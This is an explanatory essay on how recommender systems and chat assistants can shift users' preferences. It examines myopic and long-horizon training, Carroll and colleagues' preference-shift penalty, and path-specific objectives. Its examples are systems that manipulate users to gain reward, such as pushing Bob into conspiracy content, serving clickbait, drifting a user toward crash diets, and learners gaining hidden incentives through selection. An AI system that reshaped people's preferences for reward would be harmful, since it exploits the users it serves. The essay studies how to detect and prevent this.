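# Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts or Optimizing Long-Term User Outcomes

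## How harmless single sessions can add up to harm

Many AI systems, such as video feeds, news apps, music services and chat assistants, interact with the same person repeatedly. What they show people affects what those people come to like. Researchers call a change in what a user wants or likes an induced preference shift when the system itself caused it. Many induced shifts are welcome, such as those a good tutor produces. But developers often train these systems on how a single session goes, and a long series of sessions can change a person's preferences in ways that no single session would.

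Researchers have proposed two remedies. One discourages the system from changing users' preferences, or at least avoids rewarding it for doing so. The other extends training to include how users fare over weeks or months.

### Reward, episodes and horizons

In reinforcement learning, a system takes an action, such as recommending a video. The user watches or scrolls past, and the training program turns that response into a number, the reward. Training then makes high-reward actions more frequent. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which the program adds up the reward, often one session. The horizon is the number of steps ahead for which rewards are counted. With a horizon of H steps, training increases the expected value of r₀ + r₁ + … + r₍H−1₎, and whatever happens at step H or later doesn't count.

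A system's planning horizon can be much shorter than its relationship with a user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two readings of a finite horizon. Either the interaction ends after H steps, or it continues and the system looks H steps ahead again each time. An app that someone opens every evening for five years fits the second reading, and most of those five years fall outside any single horizon.

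Myopic training credits an action only for its immediate or within-episode reward. According to Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, recommender systems were traditionally myopic, but a growing number of developers were by then optimizing for long-term engagement.

### Why anyone would want a short-sighted system

Suppose developers score a recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. Accuracy can rise because the predictions get better, or because the users change in ways that make their clicks easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used this example in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They considered the second route, in many cases, a form of cheating, because the developers had specified the end and forgotten to specify the means.

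Myopic training closes that route by ignoring later rewards. A system that changes a user gives up some reward now, by making a recommendation that suits the user slightly less well today, and gains more later, when the user has become easier to please. If later rewards do not count, this trade only lowers the system's reward. In the vocabulary of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive is still *present*, because changing users would improve performance over the long run, but it is *hidden* from the learner, which behaves as if it were not there. This appeals to designers because it removes a whole class of strategies at once, without anyone having to specify what manipulation looks like.

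Krueger and colleagues cautioned that removing the incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, and it may still occur incidentally. Removing the incentive also does not give the system an incentive to keep preferences as they are. They thought this was often good, since people also change their minds because of good arguments or evidence, and designers should not want a system that works to prevent that.

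### A feed with two topics

A toy example shows how much a user's interests can shift as a side effect of recommendations. A feed covers two topics, A and B. A new user has a 52% interest in A and a 48% interest in B, and for simplicity these are also the chances that the user clicks on an item about each topic. Every session, the feed shows one item on the topic more likely to get a click, and earns a reward of 1 if the user clicks. Each showing also raises the user's interest in the displayed topic by half a percentage point and lowers their interest in the other by the same amount.

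In the first session the feed shows A because 0.52 is higher than 0.48. This moves the user to 52.5%, so A wins again in the second session by a slightly wider margin. A reaches 62% after 20 sessions, 72% after 40, and 82% after 60.

Nobody planned this drift, and the feed was not rewarded for causing it. If showing A instead lowered the user's liking for A by half a point, the feed would still open with A, because the score for that session is 0.52 either way. The drift comes from how the user responds, combined with a rule that always plays the current favourite.

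To anyone watching the click rate, though, the product would seem to be improving. Over the 60 sessions the feed gets about 40 clicks on average, compared with about 31 if the user had stayed at 52%. Carroll and colleagues argued in their 2022 paper that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well on the usual engagement metrics, as long as the user stayed engaged.

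Whether the user is worse off depends on what A and B are, so the arithmetic alone can't settle it. If A is gardening and B is cooking, the user is probably no worse off. If A is crash diets, someone who began with a nearly even interest in the two now has a strong taste for crash diets, acquired half a point at a time. No single session changed their taste enough for the user or the developer to object.

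The half-point step is an assumption, and a real user might get bored with A, but simulations give the pattern some support. In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues simulated a cohort of users whose preferences lay along a single dimension and shifted according to a model from earlier work. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning over a long horizon drove the cohort's preferences to one spot, and a myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted the opposite way. Because the users were simulated and followed an assumed rule, the result is evidence that myopic systems *can* do this, but only weak evidence of how often they do. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

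*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for governing how AI systems affect preferences, gives a more concrete example of this worry. A recommender that optimizes for immediate enjoyment may increasingly show short, fast, high-stimulation content.

### Where short sight gives no protection

In the two-topic feed, the change in the user is a by-product. Other kinds of influence raise immediate reward, so a myopic system has an incentive to exert them. Clickbait is the standard example. In the version that Carroll and colleagues analysed in 2024, a misleading item earns more reward now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers reward later. A one-step system counts only the immediate reward, so it serves clickbait to any user who is not yet disillusioned.

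It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting gives a higher reward in the present round, while cooperating improves the next one. The agent is rewarded only for the present round, so a properly myopic agent defects. Plain learning algorithms passed this test. The researchers then added an outer training loop that periodically replaced the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best-scoring ones. This could lead to high rates of failure, even though the reward was unchanged, because the outer loop selects learners by results that build up over many rounds, and cooperation improves those results.

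Ordinary commercial practice may have a similar effect. A recommender might pick each video separately, without planning, but base each choice on a predicted long-term metric, such as total watch time for the session or whether the user will return. The company deploys it, gathers data, retrains the predictor and deploys again. Carroll and colleagues prove that, if the predictions become accurate enough, this loop converges on the same policy that full reinforcement learning on that metric would have found. The effective horizon is then the longest one in the metric, which is a session for watch time and possibly months for retention. They add that poor estimates and changing conditions could weaken the effect in real products, and that no one had yet studied by how much.

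### Bob and the conspiracy content

The user at 52% and the user at 82% differ in taste, and they might not mind the difference. The main example in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues is more serious. Bob is not naturally a conspiracy theorist. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into one or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, in which case he returns to his natural state or stays in it. Bob as a conspiracy theorist and Bob in his natural state score the system's actions differently.

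| Bob at the time of the action | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

A system with a one-step horizon leaves natural Bob alone, because that earns +10 while converting him earns −100. The +100 rewards he would give after his conversion fall outside that horizon. With a horizon of three or more steps, they outweigh the initial loss.

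The same one-step system spares Bob only if he arrives unconverted. If a friend or another website has already converted him, the system compares −100 for doing nothing with +100 for showing him conspiracy content, so it shows him conspiracy content at this step and at every later one. Doing nothing for a single step would restore Bob's old outlook, but the benefits would come after the only step the system considers.

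### Whose scoring counts

The usual model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, doesn't represent Bob well because its reward function is fixed. The model consists of a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and one reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process by adding a set of mental states, each written θ, which cover anything in the person that affects how he scores events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule now covers the person as well as the world, so an action can change both what happens to Bob and how he scores it.

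With a single fixed reward function, the best policy is the one with the most expected reward. But Bob's preferences can change, and each version of him scores policies differently. The best policy by natural Bob's scoring is never to show him the content, even if he later becomes a believer. The best policy by influenced Bob's scoring is always to show it, even if he later stops believing and hates it. No policy is best by both standards, and the authors call this normative ambiguity.

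So someone has to choose whose scoring counts. A designer who doesn't think about this still makes the choice through the training set-up. For example, a click reflects the user's preferences at the moment of clicking, so a system that adds up clicks scores each moment by the preferences the user has then. This objective is called *real-time reward*.

The authors argue that we can't avoid the choice by treating Bob's mental state as just another fact about the world and writing a single reward function that takes it into account. The model can be written that way, but doing so either adopts real-time reward without defending it or leaves the original question open in different notation. They also doubt that there is a "true" Bob with stable preferences underneath the changing ones. Even if there were, they see no method for learning preferences from behaviour that would reliably identify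 those stable preferences.

The payoffs don't determine the right choice either. In an appendix, the authors apply the same four numbers to a case in which Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to work out. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and no nudge at +10. Once energized, she rates a nudge at +100 and no nudge at −100. Many people who side firmly with natural Bob will feel somewhat inclined to side with energized Diana, even though the two cases are mathematically identical. Any reason to treat them differently has to come from outside the model, from a judgement about which changes in a person are legitimate.

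### Two remedies

One remedy is to penalize the system for moving users' preferences away from a safe path, meaning a course of preference change that designers are willing to trust. One candidate, from the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues, is the natural preference path, which is how a user's preferences would have evolved without the system, approximated using random recommendations. *Constructive Alignment* also compares against a baseline, and it caps both the shift in any single step and the cumulative influence. In the two-topic feed, a half-point shift would fall within most single-step limits, but the thirty-point shift would show up in a running total. A related approach stops rewarding the system for what it gains by changing preferences, without penalizing the shift itself. Both approaches are meant to remove the system's incentive to convert Bob.

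The other remedy is to optimize for long-term outcomes. A score computed after one session cannot capture harm that takes sixty sessions to build up, so developers train on a measure of how the user fares days or months later, or on a proxy such as return visits. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, since people who feel cheated by what they clicked on may engage less later. Similarly, if a growing appetite for crash diets makes users miserable, a good enough long-term measure should detect it. But a system credited for later outcomes again has a reason to shape users into people who will produce good ones, like Bob, the contented conspiracy theorist who gives excellent ratings.

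The choice between the two remedies depends on which kind of system serves people better. Penalizing preference shifts removes the system's incentive to change users, even when a change would be good for them. Optimizing long-term outcomes rewards the system when users do well later, but the system can also earn that reward by changing the standards users will judge by.

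## Penalizing shifts away from a safe preference path

Penalizing bad preference shifts seems to require a definition of a bad shift, and nobody has a good one. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues required only that designers list a few shifts they trust, such as the changes a person would have gone through without the recommender, and be wary of anything far from those. Designers can do this even if they can't say which changes in a person are good.

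No such list will be complete, so the penalty will sometimes apply to changes that are harmless or even welcome. The authors accept this and describe the design as risk-averse. They would rather discourage some good shifts than have to define manipulation.

The penalty was also meant to preserve the system's ability to plan ahead. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier version of the work, objected that myopic training artificially limits a system's capabilities and can still produce bad shifts. If the objective penalizes shifting people's preferences, the system can use its planning to avoid shifting them.

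In their conference slides, Carroll and colleagues describe three steps: estimate the shifts a recommender would cause, flag the unwanted ones, and train the recommender to avoid them. A company could stop after the second step and use the method as a check before launch. Either way, the company has to know what users prefer, and logs don't record that.

### Inferring preferences from clicks

A recommender logs each list of items a user saw, called a slate, and the item the user picked. A pick is only indirect evidence of taste, because someone who picks a gardening video from a slate of nine gardening videos and one cooking video may not care much about gardening.

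To get from picks to preferences, Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model, which is a fixed rule for how people with given preferences choose. The rule represents the user's preferences u and each item x as vectors, or lists of numbers. The dot product u·x measures how much the user likes the item, and it is high when the two vectors point the same way. The chance of picking an item is proportional to

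(share of the slate taken up by x) × exp(β u·x).

The number β sets how closely people follow their own tastes. They pick at random from the slate if β is zero and nearly always pick their favourite if it is large. The authors assume that designers know this rule in advance, and argue that the assumption is nearly unavoidable. A mild taste followed faithfully can produce the same clicks as a strong taste followed erratically, so clicks alone can't separate the two.

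Next, a neural network takes a user's history of slates and picks and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice rule turns that distribution into predicted picks from the next slate, and training adjusts the network so that the predictions match the recorded picks. The hope is that a network can predict picks well over a long history only if it has implicitly learned how preferences change.

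Designers can then test a recommender before launching it. They take a user's history, let the new recommender produce a slate, sample the user's choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history, and repeat. From many such runs, they can forecast how a whole population's preferences would change.

But long-standing users have already adapted to the old recommender, so a forecast that starts from today takes their adapted preferences as its starting point. The penalty depends on what a user would like by now if they had followed the safe path from the beginning. The method therefore trains one more network to estimate the user's initial preferences from later picks, and another to predict how those preferences would have changed under the safe recommender. In tests, these predictions were somewhat less accurate than the other estimates, probably in part because they start from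 estimated preferences.

The authors also deliberately gave the method a wrong choice rule. The preference estimates stayed close to those of an ideal benchmark that used the exact model of the simulated users. Worse rules also predicted users' picks less accurately, which could help a real company spot a bad rule, since picks are the one thing it can check.

### From a distance to an objective

Write uₜ for the user's preferences at step t, vₜ for the preferences they would have had on the safe path, and xₜ for the item they pick. The distance between the two paths is

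D = Σₜ E[uₜ·xₜ − vₜ·xₜ],

where E stands for the expected value. At each step, D takes how much the user likes the item they picked and subtracts how much their safe-path self would have liked the same item. A user who now loves things that would have bored the safe-path self has a large D.

The experiments use two safe paths at once. On one of them the user keeps their initial preferences, u₀, forever. The other is the natural preference path, vₜ, which the authors simulate with random recommendations. People can dispute both choices, but the algebra is the same for any path. With penalty weights w₁ and w₂, the objective is engagement minus the two weighted distances:

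Σₜ E[uₜ·xₜ − w₁(uₜ·xₜ − u₀·xₜ) − w₂(uₜ·xₜ − vₜ·xₜ)].

Collecting the terms gives

Σₜ E[(1 − w₁ − w₂) uₜ·xₜ + w₁ u₀·xₜ + w₂ vₜ·xₜ].

So three versions of the same user score every item: the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have been on the natural path. In the experiments the three scores count equally. That requires 1 − w₁ − w₂ = w₁ = w₂, so each penalty weight is one third. Multiplying everything by three leaves a plain sum of the three scores and doesn't change which policy is best. (Anyone implementing this should know that the appendix's pseudocode adds the distance to the reward where the derivation subtracts it. Adding it would reward shifts, so this is presumably a slip.)

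The penalty can make the system leave Bob alone instead of showing him conspiracy content. Suppose he starts out natural and would have stayed natural on both safe paths. If the system converts him, showing him more conspiracy content scores +100 by his current preferences and −100 by those he would have had on each safe path, for a total of −100. Doing nothing scores −100, +10 and +10, for a total of −80, so even a system with a one-step horizon would stop and let him recover. A far-sighted system would never convert him, because leaving him alone while he is natural scores +30 at every step.

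Equal weights, with the two penalty weights adding up to two thirds, are only just enough for the recovery. If they added up to less than about 0.65, the one-step system would keep feeding the converted Bob. A smaller total is enough for the far-sighted system, which stops gaining from the conversion once the weights add up to more than 0.45.

### The simulation

Testing whether the method recovers people's preferences requires knowing their true preferences, which nobody can observe directly in real people. Carroll and colleagues therefore built simulated users. Each user's preferences and each item are represented as directions on a circle, and the user's liking for an item is the cosine of the angle between them. The users' preferences start out clustered around 130°. Users drift towards tastes that their feed will satisfy, and they expect future feeds to look like the current one. The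 researchers adapted this behaviour from an economic model in which people partly choose convenient preferences.

Users choose less randomly near two angles, 80° and 270°, which lets a recommender earn more engagement from them. The effect is much stronger at 270°. Under random recommendations, most users drift from their starting point of 130° towards 80°. The far-sighted recommender gains most by moving them 140 degrees, to 270°. A user at 130° would rate an item at 270° at about −0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, so this recommender trains users to like items they would initially have disliked.

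The experiment used 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, three quarters to train the networks and the rest to validate them. It compared four recommenders, each choosing among six kinds of slate. Two were myopic and two had a long horizon, and one of each pair had the penalty. For the main comparison, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users so that errors in the learned networks could not affect the results. The table gives averages over 1,000 trajectories. Engagement is how much users liked their picks at the time. The summed metric adds how much they would have liked the same picks under their initial preferences and under their natural-path preferences.

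| Training | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | engagement 5.71, summed metric 9.69 | engagement 6.20, summed metric 12.90 |
| Long-horizon | engagement 7.49, summed metric 6.33 | engagement 5.28, summed metric 16.05 |

Without the penalty, a longer horizon raises engagement by about 31% but worsens the summed metric. With the penalty, a longer horizon improves the summed metric, and the penalized long-horizon system scores best of the four. This makes sense if foresight helps with whatever objective a system has. A myopic system with the penalty picks the best slate for today by all three standards, but it can't plan for how that slate will change tomorrow's user. The paper describes the resulting behaviour as somewhat arbitrary. The system's engagement even rose slightly, from 5.71 to 6.20, although it was not trained to raise engagement over more than one step.

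With long-horizon training, the penalty reduces engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but few companies would agree. The penalized long-horizon system also gets less engagement than the ordinary myopic one, so a company that had switched to long-horizon training to increase engagement would end up with less than it had before.

The headline score of 16.05 is also weak evidence that these users were better off. It sums three parts, and the penalized systems trained on that sum while the unpenalized systems trained on only one part. A penalized system should therefore win on this measure unless it was badly trained. The score does show that the optimization worked and that some engagement remained. The separate parts are more informative. With the penalty, the initial selves' liking for the long-horizon system's picks rose from −0.08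 to 6.21, and the natural-path selves' liking rose from −1.09 to 4.57. Plots also show the users' preferences staying closer to both safe paths.

Users of the penalized long-horizon system scored their picks at 5.28, but would have scored them at 6.21 under their initial preferences. The distance from those preferences, D, was therefore negative, which turned the penalty into a small bonus. Because D can be negative, unlike an ordinary distance, it rewards a system for choosing what users would have liked more under their initial preferences than they do now.

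In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who initially wants to become a poet but hates it once he is one. A system that scores everything by his initial preferences will encourage him to become a poet, then keep encouraging him to be one after he hates it. The 2024 paper groups the 2022 method with objectives that score by the natural path, and warns that these too can reward undesirable influence, including influence that moves people away from that path. The 2022 objective does give Derek's current preferences a third of the weight, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

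### Results with learned user models

A real company couldn't train on people's true preference dynamics, so the authors repeated the long-horizon comparison using the learned networks in place of the users, first to train recommenders and then to estimate the summed metric. The next table compares those estimates with the true values.

| Long-horizon recommender | True summed metric | Estimated summed metric |
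|---|---|---|
| Trained on the users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on the users, penalty | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on the learned model, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on the learned model, penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalized recommender lost very little by training on the learned model. The estimates also correctly placed both penalized systems well above both unpenalized ones, although they reversed the order of the two penalized systems, whose true values are close. This is encouraging for anyone deciding whether a penalized recommender improves on an unpenalized one.

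However, the estimates are too high for the unpenalized systems. For the worst of the four, the estimate is more than double the true value. Most of that error is in the natural-path part, where the true score is −1.83 and the estimate is +1.48. The model predicted that the users' natural-path selves would like what the users were picking, when they would have disliked it. A designer who used these estimates to choose between a penalized and an unpenalized system would choose correctly, but one who set a pass mark of 7 would approve the worst of the four.

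The training data was also favourable. Half of it came from a recommender that showed the random recommender's slates 80% of the time, so the networks were trained on plenty of data from conditions close to the safe path. This mix was chosen to represent a company that had previously deployed something similar. A company whose logs come almost entirely from an engagement-maximizing feed would have much less data of this kind.

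### The two-topic feed under the penalty

In the feed from the previous section, showing topic A every time raised a user's interest in A from 52% to 82% in 60 sessions. One safe path holds the user's initial preferences fixed, so it stays at 52%. The other is the natural path under random recommendations, which also stays at about 52% because they show A and B equally often and the half-point steps cancel out on average.

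D works well as a warning signal. Once the user's interest in A reaches 82%, the gap between the actual user and the safe-path user is 30 percentage points per session. D totals almost nine clicks over the 60 sessions, which is the feed's entire gain from the drift.

Training on the penalized objective doesn't prevent the drift. With equal weights, A scores 52 + 52 + 52 = 156 points in the first session and B scores 48 + 48 + 48 = 144, so the feed shows A. After 60 sessions, A scores 82 + 52 + 52 = 186 and B scores 18 + 48 + 48 = 114. A's lead grows every session, so the feed keeps showing A and the user drifts to 82%, just as before. Planning ahead makes no difference, because showing A every time is the best policy for all three terms.

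The reason is that D measures whether the safe-path self would have liked the items, and the safe-path self slightly prefers A. D does not separately measure how far the user's preferences have moved. The penalty applied in the simulation and in Bob's case because the recommender was pushing people towards things their earlier selves disliked. It does not apply when a mild taste grows into a strong one, which is also how someone with a passing interest in crash diets would become strongly drawn to them.

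A heavier penalty helps only once the weights add up to more than one. At a total of 1.5, a myopic feed would switch to B whenever the user's interest in A rose above 56%, which would keep that interest near 56%. But with weights that large, the user's current liking for an item counts against it, so the feed would keep their interests steady by showing them what they enjoy less, other things being equal.

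Other kinds of penalty handle this case better. The cap on cumulative influence in *Constructive Alignment* would catch the drift because it measures the movement itself. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models how recommendations change people's interests, as Carroll and colleagues did, but seeks a trade-off between clicks and the consumption of harmful content. In a partly synthetic film-recommendation setting initialized from real data, its policies balanced clicks and harm better than the baselines did. In the two-topic feed, a five-point penalty on every crash-diet item would be enough to make the feed open with cooking. But someone would first have to label the crash diets as harmful, and much of the appeal of a safe path was that it avoided that kind of judgement.

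### What the authors left open

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that their simulation was far from a real product. They chose an environment in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and not every real setting has that property. They also expected real people's preferences to depend on beliefs about the world, whereas the simulated users had beliefs only about what the feed would show next. Modelling those broader beliefs might take far more data, and more varied data. The method also requires a choice model. Designers could penalize shifts in behaviour instead, but then they could no longer separate what people do from what they like.

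The paper also expresses doubt about its own notion of a preference. Its model defines a preference as whatever drives a person's choices at a given moment, so it represents long-term preferences poorly. Someone who watches trashy television every night but wishes they didn't would be modeled as simply liking trashy television.

Ashton and Franklin (2022) focused on this in a direct reply, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They found the idea of penalizing the wrong kind of shift promising but the execution lacking, because the method doesn't account for which preferences users want to have. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms and would like to enjoy them. A recommender that helped with this would cause a welcome shift, but a comparison with random recommendations can't distinguish it from an unwelcome one. They suggested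 that a system could tell people how a recommendation was likely to change them and ask first. They admitted that a system might then start changing which preferences people want to have, and nobody knew how hard that would be.

The objection is good, but it applies more to the list of safe paths than to the penalty. If designers could learn that a user hoped to acquire a taste for mushrooms, they could in principle add that path to the list without changing the rest of the method. The hard part would be learning such hopes reliably for millions of people.

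### Evidence from real users

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this penalty on real recommender users or on a chat assistant, but researchers have tested some of its assumptions.

The closest real-world evidence concerns the random recommender. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on an Indian video platform similar to TikTok. For one month, 2 million randomly chosen users received random posts in place of their personalized feed, while 6 million others kept the usual algorithm. The random feed cut users' exposure to toxic posts by 27% and their time on the platform by 35%. The users who had previously seen the most toxic content reported spending more time on other platforms.

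This complicates using random recommendations to build a safe path. The simulated users had to pick something from every slate. Carroll and colleagues called this assumption unrealistic and proposed adding an option to pick nothing. Real users have that option, and many took it. Someone who leaves a random feed for a rival app's personalized one is no longer following the path that the random recommender was meant to represent.

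Kalra also surveyed more than 8,000 users afterwards and found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, with enough precision to rule out a difference as small as five percentage points. Users with the random feed were 18% more likely to share a toxic post once they had seen one, which suggests they were seeking out what they already liked. Kalra concluded that tastes on the platform were largely fixed. If that is right, then for political attitudes at least, the personalized and random paths differ little, and penalizing the gap between them would prevent very little change.

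But the experiment switched personalization off for people who were already using the platform, and a month of random posts didn't change their attitudes much. The penalty requires a comparison with the attitudes they would have had if they had never used the personalized feed, and the experiment couldn't measure those. A month is also short compared with the years over which a feed might shape someone.

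Chat assistants are a harder case in some ways, and there is better evidence that they change people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short discussions with a chatbot made people's moral judgements more lenient or more stringent. The effects lasted at least two weeks and grew over that time. The experiment measured this influence without training the chatbot to limit it, so it does not show whether a penalty would work.

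The method would need some changes to work for conversations instead of feeds. A chat assistant writes a reply instead of offering a slate, so the user makes no selection for a choice model to explain. A second language model with a written persona could play the user, replacing the learned user model. Designers could run the same persona with the assistant under test and with a safe one, and compare the two simulated users afterwards.

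*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) gives a reason to distrust that comparison. It compared pairs of simulated users who had identical personas but were exposed to different conditions. In several major families of models, even traits that no conversation could alter, such as the user's race, differed between conditions, so the simulation had drifted into portraying different people. If that happened while designers were estimating D for a chat assistant, part of the measured distance would be the difference between two people, and they would penalize the assistant for it. The paper found that specifying the persona more fully, including the traits most likely to drift, reduces the problem.

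## Objectives that ignore influence running through the user's preferences

A penalty on preference change can reward a system for preventing a user's preferences from changing. Suppose a friend teaches someone to cook, and the penalty counts any movement away from the tastes that person started with. The system then scores higher if it hides cooking videos until the new interest fades. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed scoring each action as though it had no effect on users' preferences. Users remain free to change, and the system has no incentive to shift their preferences or keep them fixed.

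The system's actions still affect real users. The proposal changes only how the system is rewarded for those effects, so the proposal's safety depends on what happens to people when a system influences them as a side effect.

### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues split the world into a robust part, which designers know how to reward, and a delicate part, which they don't. A video company may know exactly what bandwidth costs, so it can safely reward a recommender for saving bandwidth. It is much less likely to know which political beliefs its users should hold.

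A state is delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. A state is *subtle* if it is hard to write a reward for. People may not agree on any ranking of political views, or may think it unethical to build one into a machine. Even where a ranking exists, the public may not trust the designers to write it down. Some subtle states are not psychological. For instance, the law may forbid a trading system from deliberately moving a market price, and a system that can rewrite its own reward function can also delete the penalty for rewriting it.

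A state is *manipulable* if deliberate action can easily make it worse. A system with an incentive to influence such a state is therefore dangerous, and the proposal removes that incentive.

Removing the incentive to influence a state is enough only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that a system without that incentive is unlikely to harm it. The authors compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right spots but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. Kalra's experiment in India mildly supports this, since a month without the personalized feed had no detectable effect on users' political attitudes.

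A single example of behaviour that looks harmless but damages people proves that a state is unstable. Proving that a state is stable is much harder, and the authors call it an open challenge.

### Tracing the routes to reward

Designers have to find an incentive before they can remove it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) showed how to find incentives with a causal influence diagram of the training set-up. The diagram's nodes represent the system's decisions, the reward and everything else that matters, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

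In the recommender example, the system decides which posts to show and earns reward for clicks. In the causal diagram, one arrow runs from posts to clicks, because people click on posts that interest them. Another runs from posts to the user's opinions, and a third from opinions to clicks. The designers are happy for the system to earn clicks by the direct route but object to the route through opinions. By that route, the system might, for example, show posts that stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict.

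The authors define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X by a thought experiment. Let the system's decision have its usual effects on everything except X, and give X the value it would have had under some other decision d. Write U for the total reward and U_{X_d} for the reward in this altered case. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U].

In words, the system's influence on X makes a difference to its reward.

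They then prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if its arrows lead from the decision to X and on to the reward, so designers can check for such incentives by tracing the arrows. The user's influenced opinions lie on such a path. The system would gain if it could change the user's original opinions, but they aren't on such a path because no arrow leads to them from the posts. *MONA* (2025) applies the same test to a form of short-sighted training and finds no incentive to control later states.

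The test needs no numbers, so designers can run it before they know how strongly posts affect opinions. For the same reason, they can't use it to determine whether an incentive is strong or trivial.

### Building the objective

A path-specific objective counts an action's effects along the permitted routes and ignores those that run through delicate state. For one decision, the calculation has four steps:

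1. Choose a default action, ā, to compare against.
2. Work out how the user's preferences would evolve if the system took the default action. Call the result Z_ā.
3. Put Z_ā in place of the preferences that the candidate action, a, would really produce.
4. Add up the reward for taking a now and following an expected policy, π, afterwards.

Farquhar and colleagues write the resulting score as U_{π, Z_ā, a}. The full objective also subtracts the reward expected under the default action, but this lowers every candidate's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. Everything outside the delicate state responds to the real action a. Because no arrow now leads from the action to the preferences, there is no incentive to control them according to the diagram test.

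A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) illustrated the effect of the substitution with an example. A site picks a sequence of five posts, and at each step the user either clicks on the next post or leaves. A user always has a 50% chance of clicking on a cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post, but anyone who reads it becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post.

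Five cat posts get 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5⁵ clicks on average, or about 0.97. Five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2, so an ordinary click-maximizer shows pandas. Under the path-specific objective, the designers score the panda sequence as if the user's opinion of pandas had not changed. That gives 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁵, or about 0.66, so the system shows cats and gets about half the clicks it could have had.

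The result depends on the values in step 2. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to get them.

| Source of the values | When it works | Version in their recommender simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Default policy: how preferences would evolve under a trusted system | Designers can simulate the whole system well | Uniformly random recommendations |
| Forecast rule: how preferences tend to evolve from their present state | Designers know the usual pattern of change | Each user's favourite topic grows slightly more appealing at every step |
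| Frozen state: preferences stay as they are | Designers can record the state and expect little change | Each user's initial preferences |

The authors consider the default policy to be the most principled and the other two to be heuristics. All three meet the main requirement that the substituted preferences not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated. Filling in the preferences that the system's own behaviour produces would bring back ordinary reinforcement learning, in which influence through the user's preferences counts toward the objective.

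### The person on the path

The first test is a small puzzle in which a system has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route always earns 1 point, because the ice cream has melted by the time the system arrives. The short route earns 10 points, but a person is standing on it and blocking the way. The system can push the person into the river, which earns no points itself but clears the path.

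The person's position is the delicate state. An ordinary system barges and then takes the short way, earning 10 points. For the path-specific system, the designers score each plan as if the person stayed on the path. The short way therefore remains blocked in the calculation, so barging gains nothing and the system takes the long way for 1 point.

To compare the two systems by a better standard, the authors add a return that subtracts 11 points for barging. Neither system trains on this return.

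| System | Behaviour | Ordinary return | Return that penalizes barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long way, but takes the short way if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In a puzzle this simple, designers could just write the penalty. The method is for cases where they can't.

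The last row shows that the system still responds to the delicate state. If it accidentally knocks the person into the river, it takes the short path, which is now open. This works because the designers freeze the person's current position. If they had frozen the starting position, the system would have taken the long path even though the short one was open.

With users, the same flexibility is a drawback. Like the one-step system in the first section, a path-specific system would leave natural Bob alone but keep showing him conspiracy content if he arrived already converted, because it takes his preferences on arrival as its starting point. The equal-weight penalty in the previous section would have let him recover, because two of its three terms used the preferences he kept on the safe paths. A path-specific system would let him recover only if its designers had a record of his original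 preferences and froze them.

### A simulated recommender

For a more realistic test, Farquhar and colleagues borrowed a simulation from Krueger and colleagues with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks learn to recommend articles, and every ten steps the program replaces the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best. An outer loop of this kind can reward long-run influence even when each network learns only from immediate clicks, as described in the first section.

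Users in the simulation who click on an article become more loyal, so they show up more often, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. The authors treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they thought a company may fairly build loyalty by giving good service. They then changed the scores that decide which networks get copied, replacing each network's real results with those it would have had if users' preferences had taken the substituted values.

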